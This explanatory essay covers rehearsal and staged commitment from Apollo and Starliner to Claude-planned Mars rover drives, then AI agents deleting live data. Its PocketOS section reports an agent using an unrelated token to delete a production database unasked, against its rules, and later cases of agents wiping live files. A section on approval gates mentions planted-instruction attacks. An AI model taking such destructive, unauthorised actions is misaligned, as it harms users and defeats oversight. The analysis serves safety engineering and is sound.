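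The simulation two weeks earlier very probably saved the landing, because the same officer had aborted the simulated landing over almost the same alarm. It is less clear that the simulation saved lives, since the crew could have aborted, though no crew had ever done so during a real landing.

Luck played a part, because the trainers could have picked another fault. But they had improved their odds by asking Garman, who knew where the computer was weak. The team also had time to correct its mistake. If Koos had run the exercise the day before launch, the team might have learned that it misunderstood the alarms but not had time to work out the right responses.

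Other evidence about the rules is less specific. Keyser reports that NASA had worked out a response in advance for about 80% of the problems in Apollo flights. Kranz and Covington give the same figure, but neither source explains the count, which included trivial problems. There was also no similar programme without mission rules to compare Apollo with.

Tindall admitted that, to his knowledge, the detailed monitoring his groups devised never found anything unacceptable in the guidance system on any Apollo flight. He thought they had gone "a little too far" in planning for failures, because too many backup procedures can confuse a crew. But the arguments had taught everyone how the systems worked, and he did not see how NASA could have flown the missions without them.

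This knowledge helped when lightning struck Apollo 12 about 37 seconds after launch in November 1969. The strike cut off the spacecraft's main power supply and scrambled its telemetry. Controller John Aaron asked the crew to switch to a backup unit for processing the readings. Once the data was restored, Aaron could see that the three fuel cells had disconnected, and the crew reconnected them within three minutes of launch.

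A simulation before Apollo 9 also exposed a missing checklist. A trainer criticised Kranz's team for leaving the lunar module fully powered during a simulated emergency, and the team began writing checklists for shutting down the module's equipment. On Apollo 13 in April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon, and the astronauts had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. Kranz called the shutdown checklists the "first line of defense".

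### From Apollo 7 to Apollo 10

NASA also rehearsed the mission in space, one part at a time. Before these flights, on 27 January 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a countdown on the ground in the real Apollo 1 spacecraft, which was filled with pure oxygen. A simulator would have avoided this danger, but it could not have tested the spacecraft itself.

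Kranz told his controllers that they shared the blame. They knew that pure oxygen was dangerous but had stopped worrying about it, because every Mercury and Gemini flight had used it safely. This was the same normalisation of deviance seen in the Challenger disaster 19 years later. The test had also been going badly, and any of them could have called it off.

NASA then flew the Saturn V rocket and the lunar module without crews before starting a series of crewed flights.

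| Flight | What it tested for the first time | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 7, October 1968 | The command module with a crew, in Earth orbit | The lunar module with a crew, and the trip to the Moon |
| Apollo 8, December 1968 | Flying to the Moon, orbiting it and returning | The lunar module with a crew |
| Apollo 9, March 1969 | The lunar module with a crew, in Earth orbit | The lunar module near the Moon |
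| Apollo 10, May 1969 | The whole mission except the landing, including a low pass over the surface | The final descent, the landing and the takeoff from the Moon |

The sequence was less cautious than it looks. NASA had planned to fly the command and lunar modules together in an orbit reaching about 4,000 miles above the Earth before sending anyone to the Moon. The lunar module was late, and Kraft thought this flight was too conservative for the schedule. In August 1968, he told Kranz that NASA would propose sending Apollo 8 to the Moon in December without a lunar module. The crew would have no second spacecraft to shelter in, so an explosion like the one on Apollo 13 would almost certainly have killed them.

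Four successful flights are also weak evidence of reliability, since the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 53%. The flights were much more useful for finding faults. On Apollo 7, for example, the batteries would not charge fully in space, and engineers could investigate this on the ground. By July 1969, the landing crew had to do only a few things that nobody had done before.

### The Artemis sequence

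NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, began with a much longer gap between flights. Artemis I sent an empty Orion capsule around the Moon in November 2022. The capsule's heat shield lost material in unexpected places on the way back. NASA kept the shield's design for the next flight but changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and back in April 2026.

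Artemis III was then supposed to land people on the Moon. Its crew would have been the first to board the new lander, in lunar orbit, without an earlier rehearsal like Apollo 9 or Apollo 10. In February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that Artemis III would instead stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. The first landing would move to Artemis IV, in 2028. NASA also dropped a planned upgrade to the rocket, to avoid changing the design between flights.

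The new Artemis III resembles Apollo 9. If the docking system fails, the astronauts can be home within hours instead of days. The plan still has no crewed dress rehearsal near the Moon like Apollo 10, so the Artemis IV crew would have to do more things for the first time than Armstrong's crew did. As of December 2026, Artemis II is the only Artemis flight to have carried a crew.

### Starliner's missing rehearsal

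Testing every part of a mission separately can miss faults in how the parts fit together. On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. Starliner had set its clock from the rocket before launch but read the wrong value, so the clock was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission. It missed an engine burn and used so much fuel on small thruster firings that it could not reach the station.

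Boeing had tested the software in segments. A joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated, just before the clock error would have caused trouble. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, later said that a continuous test from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, which is little time to spend on preventing a failed flight.

While Starliner was still in orbit, engineers rechecked its software and found a second error, which could have made the discarded service module bump into the capsule before re-entry. They fixed the error in time, and the capsule landed safely after a two-day flight. Boeing could repeat the test because nobody had been aboard. It set aside $410 million for the second flight, which took place in May 2022.

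### Starship and paying for retries

SpaceX has planned for such retries in developing Starship, a very large reusable rocket. It flies uncrewed prototypes, expects to lose some, and changes the next ones based on what failed. On the first full test in April 2023, several engines failed, and the rocket tumbled and broke up about four minutes after launch. On the second, the two stages separated but both were lost. The third reached space and broke up on re-entry. On the fourth, in June 2024, both stages made controlled descents to the sea.

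NASA had taken a similar risk with the Saturn V, testing all three stages together on its first flight in 1967. Kranz pointed out that this would save time if it worked and wreck a lot of hardware if it didn't. But NASA had few Saturn Vs to lose, while SpaceX set up a factory to build one prototype after another.

This is trial and error, which most of the practices in surgery, aviation and nuclear power exist to replace. It is possible only when a company can afford to lose the vehicle and can build another soon. The vehicle must also send back enough data before it is destroyed for engineers to find the cause, and the damage must not reach anyone who has not accepted the risk. SpaceX has not always met the last condition. The first Starship launch threw chunks of concrete from the pad across the surrounding area. In January and March 2025, Starships broke up over the Atlantic and the Caribbean,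 and airliners had to divert or wait to avoid the debris.

These conditions also no longer hold once people are aboard. A version of Starship is one of the two landers that NASA plans to use for Artemis. SpaceX can crash empty landers for as long as it can pay for them, but the first landing with a crew will have to succeed.

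## Mars rover drives planned by an AI model

The engineers who drive NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars may wait 20 minutes for a signal, while Apollo 11's flight controllers saw data about three seconds old and could talk to a crew. Because of this delay, and because nobody on Mars can free the rover if it gets stuck, the engineers have to find the mistakes in a drive before they send the commands. In December 2025 they let Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plan two drives, but people still decided whether to send its plans.

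### Why nobody can steer from Earth

Mars was about 362 million kilometres away at the time, and a radio signal takes 20 minutes to cover that distance. On the second drive, the rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 98 metres an hour. Even if a driver on Earth had watched live pictures and ordered a stop as soon as a hazard appeared, the picture would have been 20 minutes old and the order would have taken another 20 minutes to arrive. By then the rover would have gone

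98 × 40/60 ≈ 65 metres

past the place in the picture. In practice, the drivers have no live pictures. They send a whole drive at once and see the results later.

One bad drive can end a rover's travels. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again, as Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* recounts. Engineers spent months practising escape manoeuvres with a test rover on Earth, but none of the manoeuvres freed Spirit. It could no longer tilt its solar panels towards the winter sun, and NASA last heard from it in March 2010.

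### How people plan a drive

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates Perseverance. Its rover drivers have used much the same method for 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026):

1. They study images of the terrain and data on the rover's condition.
2. They sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint, the rover starts on a new set of instructions.
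3. They run the commands through a simulation, review the result and correct the route.
4. They transmit the plan through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. The rover carries it out and sends back images and data for the next plan.

This is a form of staged commitment. The rover stops after each drive, and the drivers can check where it is before they choose the next one.

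Planning this way takes a lot of work, which earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) found to be one of the main limits on what a Mars mission can achieve. Perseverance's robotic operations team is also shrinking. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 members left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of them.

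### Claude's two routes

JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving rovers. They worked in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Claude used images taken from Mars orbit and data on the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built each route from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

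This kind of self-criticism takes little effort, and a mistake at this stage harms nothing. But Claude checked its route against the same images it had used to draw it, so it could not find hazards those images didn't show. A surgeon who judges their own view of the bile ducts has a similar problem.

The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic says this was a way to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards, while JPL says it tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's software. The number of variables shows how closely the simulation tracks the rover, but not how much it includes about the ground.

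When the rover drivers reviewed the routes, they found a problem that Claude could not have seen because it did not have the images taken from the ground. Those images showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. The orbital camera resolves details of 25 cm at best (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*), and a rover wheel is only about twice that wide.

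Anthropic calls the engineers' changes minor, but NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that people also planned the opening stretch of the second drive, using the rover's own images. JPL's announcement that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong. Its statement that the AI used the same imagery as human planners is also too strong if Anthropic is right that Claude had not seen the ground-level images.

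Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. According to NASA, the rover stayed very close to its planned path on the second drive.

### What the rover could still change

Between waypoints, Perseverance can steer itself with software called AutoNav. AutoNav uses pairs of camera images to build a 3D view of the ground ahead, then picks a safe path while the rover keeps moving (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). On 10 December, AutoNav compared possible paths from moment to moment, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. It could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map beforehand.

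The drivers decide how much freedom the software has on each stretch. The table lists the main driving modes and each mode's share of the total distance up to 11 December 2025, using figures from Maimone and colleagues.

| Mode | What the rover does about hazards ahead | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around them | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Stops before reaching them | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the commanded path regardless | 23.4% |

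JPL's engineers often say that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Under Verma and colleagues' definition, that figure includes unguarded stretches where the rover mapped the ground but did not use the map to steer.

The rover also stops by itself if it finds no safe path, slips too much or loses track of its position, or if a motor draws too much current. Verma and colleagues regard most stops for lack of a path as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about. Unlike a pilot past V1, the rover can stop, and it can usually then wait for a new plan, which gives the drivers a retry.

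When a rover stops often, people may have to do more of the driving. In spring 2024, AutoNav's cautious settings kept it from finding a way through difficult ground, so people had to guide the rover themselves for two months.

AutoNav's cameras measure the shape of the ground but not how soft it is. In autumn 2024, planners chose a route up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked easy and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was loose, and wheel slip repeatedly ended drives early. The drivers noticed rocks showing through on the north side of the hill, guessed that the ground there would be firmer, and got the rover up that way, partly by driving it backwards. The scientists gave up on another site after slip exceeded 94%, meaning that the rover advanced less than six metres when its wheels turned far enough to cover 100.

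People had planned those routes, and a model working from orbital images could easily make the same mistake. The rover detects slip by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far its surroundings have shifted in its own pictures. This works only once the rover is on the soft ground, so the slip limit has to stop it while it can still drive out.

### Separating the plan from the power to act

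Claude produced commands that had no effect until JPL sent them. An AI agent with direct access to a live system can carry out a plan as soon as it makes one. For Mars drives, reviewing the commands adds little delay because the drivers have to send them in batches anyway.

A bad route would have had to get past the simulation, the rover drivers and the rover's own protections. These checks add less safety if they would miss the same problems. The simulation can reveal a faulty command, but if it uses the same terrain data as the model, it will omit any hazard missing from those data. The drivers used ground-level images to correct the route, and the rover's cameras view the ground from even closer. But the simulation, the drivers and the cameras could all miss soft sand that looks firm, leaving only the slip limit to protect the rover.

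People can also review work less carefully when it is usually right. Degani and Wiener saw pilots skim checklists because the switches were nearly always set correctly. If Claude's routes keep needing only minor changes, drivers on a smaller team will be tempted to check them less closely.

Somebody other than the model must also control the protections. In late 2024, Perseverance kept stopping because it was crossing ground so featureless that it could not track its own movement. For a drive on 3 December, the drivers turned off the usual response to these failures and required the tracking to work only once every 20 metres. Maimone and colleagues explain that the rover was designed to free itself even after its wheels had spun through 20 metres without moving it forward, and that the ground there was firm. The change was reasonable, and the drive succeeded. But if a model could relax such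 limits so that its own route passed, the protections would no longer be separate from the plan.

A keep-in zone also protects the rover only if its position estimate is accurate, and that estimate becomes less certain the farther the rover drives. On 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres, Perseverance corrected its position by matching its pictures to an orbital map. The processor that does the matching has faulty memory, so the rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. That day the first attempt failed and the next two agreed. Repeating the calculation catches random memory errors, but a mistake in the program or the map would produce the same wrong answer each time.

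### What two drives can show

Both drives succeeded, but with only two attempts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 78%, so we can infer almost nothing about how often such a plan would fail. The drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). People had also edited the routes, and AutoNav could steer around obstacles, so the successes weren't due to Claude's planning alone, and nobody knows what would have happened if JPL had sent its first version.

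The demonstration had no control, and JPL has not published a comparison with human-planned routes over the same ground or a count of the corrections each kind of route needed. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve planning time, but neither JPL nor Anthropic has published measurements to support this. All the first-hand accounts come from NASA, JPL and Anthropic, which sells the model. Maimone and colleagues' technical paper covers the rover's driving up to December 2025 but does not discuss the two drives.

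JPL could learn much more without risking the rover. Engineers could give the model images taken before past drives, including the drives on the slippery slope, and compare its routes with what the rover later found. They could also ask drivers to review a mix of human and AI routes without knowing which were which, and plant errors in some routes to see how many the drivers catch.

### AI planning since December 2025

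Neither NASA nor JPL appears to have announced another drive planned by a generative AI model. In August 2026, Brown mentioned only the two December demonstrations, and *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) said NASA was still testing AI route planning. NASA's mission blog, *Perseverance Rover Updates*, had no posts between December 2025 and September 2026, so another drive could have gone unreported.

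Perseverance uses other AI software every day. Since October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has adjusted the timing of the rover's activities to conditions on Mars and to how long each task actually takes, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. The program is separate from Claude's route planning.

Ho and colleagues, at Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center, divide the work differently. They tested their system on a simulated rover, modelled on NASA's VIPER, that has 24 hours to drill at three sites near the Moon's south pole. A conventional planning program simulates many possible journeys and chooses the route. A language model explains the route to scientists and reruns the planner when they want to try something else, but it cannot overrule the planner. In one example, a user changed the order of the sites,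 and the planner calculated that the trip would take 24.45 hours, which is over the limit.

The researchers expect people to trust this arrangement more because the language model has no direct influence on the route. The model could still influence it indirectly, since scientists may approve or reject a route because of what the model tells them. In tests with GPT-5.4 as the assistant and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90.9% of the answers were faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7% when the assistant had no tools or documents. When the two models swapped roles, the full system scored only 65.3%, so the result may depend on the judge as well as the assistant. Even at 90.9%, about one answer in eleven could mislead the person who has to approve the route.

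## AI agents that deleted live data

JPL reviewed the Mars rover plans before sending them, but a coding agent's commands usually take effect within seconds. In 2026, several agents reportedly deleted data from production systems, the live systems that users depend on. How much data the agents' users recovered depended largely on whether there was a copy the agent could not reach.

### The PocketOS deletion

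PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next.

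The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know it could also delete storage.

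The agent sent the token with a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The command deleted the volume that held the production database. The API didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS's recent backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, according to Crane. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

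The agent's written instructions should have discouraged the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. (Git is a program that keeps earlier versions of code.) The rule did not literally cover a command to Railway, but the agent acknowledged that deleting a database volume was far worse than the rule's examples. It also wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

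This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is true. The command the agent sent is much better evidence of what it did.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the stray token and the immediate deletion but disputes other parts of Crane's version. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups for every customer at another site. Railway recovered the database after Crane's post, and both parties say the data is back, according to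 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

When people deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing it, but its API erased volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS incident (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

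### Three later cases

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing share options, working only on copies of the files. Ten of the 11 jobs went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but points to another place on the computer, and these pointed to the developer's live files.

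The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders when it cleared out the test copy, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). It deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds. The agent also deleted Git's stored versions of the files, which were on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

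The developer may have trusted the agent more after ten good results. But based on ten successes alone, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the 95% upper bound). The only source for this account is the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

In October, the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before release. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blame an AI agent with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts may be true if a person gave an agent more access than it needed, but neither side has published enough to settle this. The backup system also failed, so the editors have to cut the season again from the raw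 footage, which survived.

On 4 November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while it was supposed to be renumbering pages. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

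### How often agents take irreversible actions

News reports cannot show how common such mistakes are, because correct deletions go unreported. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a broader picture, based on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Claude classified each one from the text around it. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

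A small share can still matter when an agent takes many actions. At that rate, 1,000 actions include

1,000 × 0.008 = 8

irreversible ones. Suppose that the agent gets each of these wrong 1% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one lasting error is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Over 10,000 actions, with 80 irreversible ones, it rises to about 55%.

The 1% is only an illustration, and real errors are probably not independent. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy may get the next ten steps wrong too. If errors cluster like this, more runs will finish without an error, but a run that goes wrong may do much more damage.

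Anthropic's percentages are also rough. Its researchers checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but that it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

The researchers could not tell real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest actions looked like security exercises. They examined each action alone, so they could not see how a series of actions fitted together. The sample covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. All irreversible actions count equally toward the 0.8%, whether an agent sends a customer a clumsy email or deletes a company's records.

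### Approving actions or watching for trouble

Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic studied how people supervise it and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information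 or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

Watching an agent works for mistakes that develop slowly. It would hardly have helped at PocketOS, where a person would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop it before it reached Railway. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval for every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells these agents. The conclusion still seems right for actions that are easy to reverse, but irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

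Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments. The agent at PocketOS could have asked Crane about the credentials but did not.

### What an undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

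- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to undo the action already has the authority to restore that state, without needing another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

Railway had copies of PocketOS's data, but Crane did not have the authority to restore them and had to wait. By the time the data was restored, the rental firms had already faced customers that Saturday without their records.

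Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples here are simplified.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a file | Act alone |
| R1 | The earlier state can return exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that can be removed later | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
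| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access a system | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending confidential data to a stranger | Never act alone |

If an action has several effects, the worst one decides its class. Actions that the system doesn't recognise count as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether undoing works. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases somebody else edited it afterwards. They compared three ways to remove the agent's change, using four versions of the file. The results were the same for all four versions.

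| Later edit by somebody else | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a different paragraph | Later edit lost | File left as it was | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | File left as it was | File left as it was |

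Restoring a saved copy can therefore destroy good work done since the mistake. PocketOS faced this risk because the rental firms were already working from the three-month-old backup, and simply replacing it with the recovered database would have erased whatever they had entered in the meantime.

Git and a small database program called SQLite had similar problems. After a colleague saved a new version in Git, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version and left the agent's. In SQLite, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have counted this as a success. SQLite's rollback command, which is meant to return the database to an earlier state, had nothing to reverse because the tool had already made the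 agent's updates final.

These experiments used a few artificial examples, so they show ways in which an undo can fail but not how often it does.

Actions are also hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draw up a registry of 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools the registry placed in R1, but Sufi put only two of the 148 tools in that class. Sufi's judgments about who might see a change and who could reverse it often differed from those in the registry.

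This agreement is weak, especially since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings an AI had suggested. The sample did include extra tools from the difficult middle classes, so agreement across the whole registry might be better. But an operator who relies on such a list could let an agent act alone on something nobody can restore.

### Making mistakes easier to reverse

A test copy lets an agent fail without harm, as a simulator does for a pilot, but only if nothing connects the copy to the live system. The junctions connected the developer's test copy to live files, and a stray token gave the PocketOS agent access to production. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Separate credentials protect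 live data better than a label does, because an agent that misreads the label still cannot get in.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can damage. A Railway token can cover an account, a workspace, or a single environment within a project, such as staging. A token for staging alone could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane's token was for managing web addresses, presumably including live ones, so limiting it to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. Crane wants tokens that also limit the type of action. Whoever sets up an agent also needs to keep more powerful tokens out of its reach, because the agent may find and use them.

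With delayed deletion, the system hides the data immediately but erases it later. Railway's 48-hour wait is a form of staged commitment, because the deletion can still be undone for two days after the command. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, as Crane did within minutes. It does not protect against an agent that leaves the volume in place and overwrites the records inside it.

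People also need to know how to recover data during the delay before permanent deletion. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway user describes deleting the wrong volume and then reattaching it to a service. Railway listed the volume as ready, but the volume was still due for deletion and the user could not read its data.

Independent backups protect against more kinds of mistake, provided the agent cannot delete them along with the original. Dropbox's copies met this condition, but the developer's Git history did not. As with the separate checks on a rover's route, a second safeguard adds little if the same error can defeat both. Teams also need to practice restoring from their backups, which might have revealed the fault in the Swedish show's system before the editors needed it.

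Restoring even a good backup loses any work done since it was made. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily copy will contain the error, and the company will have to restore a weekly one.

An approval gate makes the agent wait until a person or a separate program permits an action. If the gate stops only irreversible actions, then at Anthropic's rate a person has to consider 8 requests in every 1,000 actions. Suppose that the person catches nine out of ten errors. The chance of a lasting error in the earlier illustration then falls from about 8% to

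1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008

or just under 1%. Somebody who has to approve all 1,000 actions may stop reading them, like the pilots who skimmed their checklists.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated what an approval gate would catch by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to specific actions. A simple gate that required approval before any change would have stopped 18 of those actions. Their own gate would have stopped all 29, because it also required approval before an agent that had read data contacted an outside address. Even opening a web page can leak data, because the request may contain it.

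In 1,209 harmless runs, the extra protection would have raised the number of approval requests only slightly, from 1,895 with the simple gate to 1,904, or about 1.6 per run in both cases. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating web pages as possible leaks. No one approved or refused requests during the replay, so it cannot show whether people would have made the right decisions.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the gate. Railway's dashboard had protections, but the agent avoided them by using the API. Asking the user to type a volume's name is a common safeguard against human slips, but it would not stop an agent that can type the name too. Crane suggests sending the approval request by text message or email, which works only if the agent cannot read and answer those messages.

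### Sent messages and other lasting effects

None of these measures can undo a message once somebody has read it. If an agent emails one customer's medical records to another, the company can delete its own copy and apologise, but the recipient still knows what the records contained. A backup doesn't help, because it only protects against losing information. The company has to catch the mistake before the message leaves, by holding outgoing mail for a few minutes or requiring approval for it.

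Mistaken payments are sometimes easier to correct, because the recipient may return the money. This compensates for the mistake but doesn't fully undo it, since the person who was short may already have missed a rent payment.

Agents that operate machines can also cause physical damage, and restoring the control software to an earlier state would not repair it. Anthropic's sample included actions that appeared to move containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, although some actions in the sample may have been simulated.

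Rollback can even make things worse. If somebody restores an agent to a state saved before it made a payment, the agent may have no record of the payment and pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to restrict what a restored agent repeats.

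## Tests, checklists and rehearsal for AI agents

Backups and narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. Developers also try to make harmful mistakes rarer, and several of their methods resemble those of pilots, surgeons and reactor crews. Developers test agents in copies of real systems, give them written rules, have them preview actions and organise them into teams. But the best-known measure of what agents can do is based on average success, and irreversible tasks need a much stricter measure.

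### Succeeding half the time

That measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would take to do a task on which the agent should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A 50% success rate is useful for a programming problem that the agent can try again, but it would be unacceptable for moving a hospital's only copy of its records.

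METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Measuring that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A rough calculation shows how much shorter it might be. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall with task length t roughly as

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b

where p is the probability of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the odds fall. Suppose that h is 27 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that. The odds at 80% are 4 to 1, so 5^b = 4 and b is about 0.86. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, which gives

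t = 27 hours / 99^(1/0.86) ≈ 8 minutes

For 99.9%, the same formula gives about half a minute.

These figures are only illustrations, because the one-fifth is an assumption and the curve is least certain at this end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking 30. A smooth curve through that range could be badly wrong. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth barely changed.

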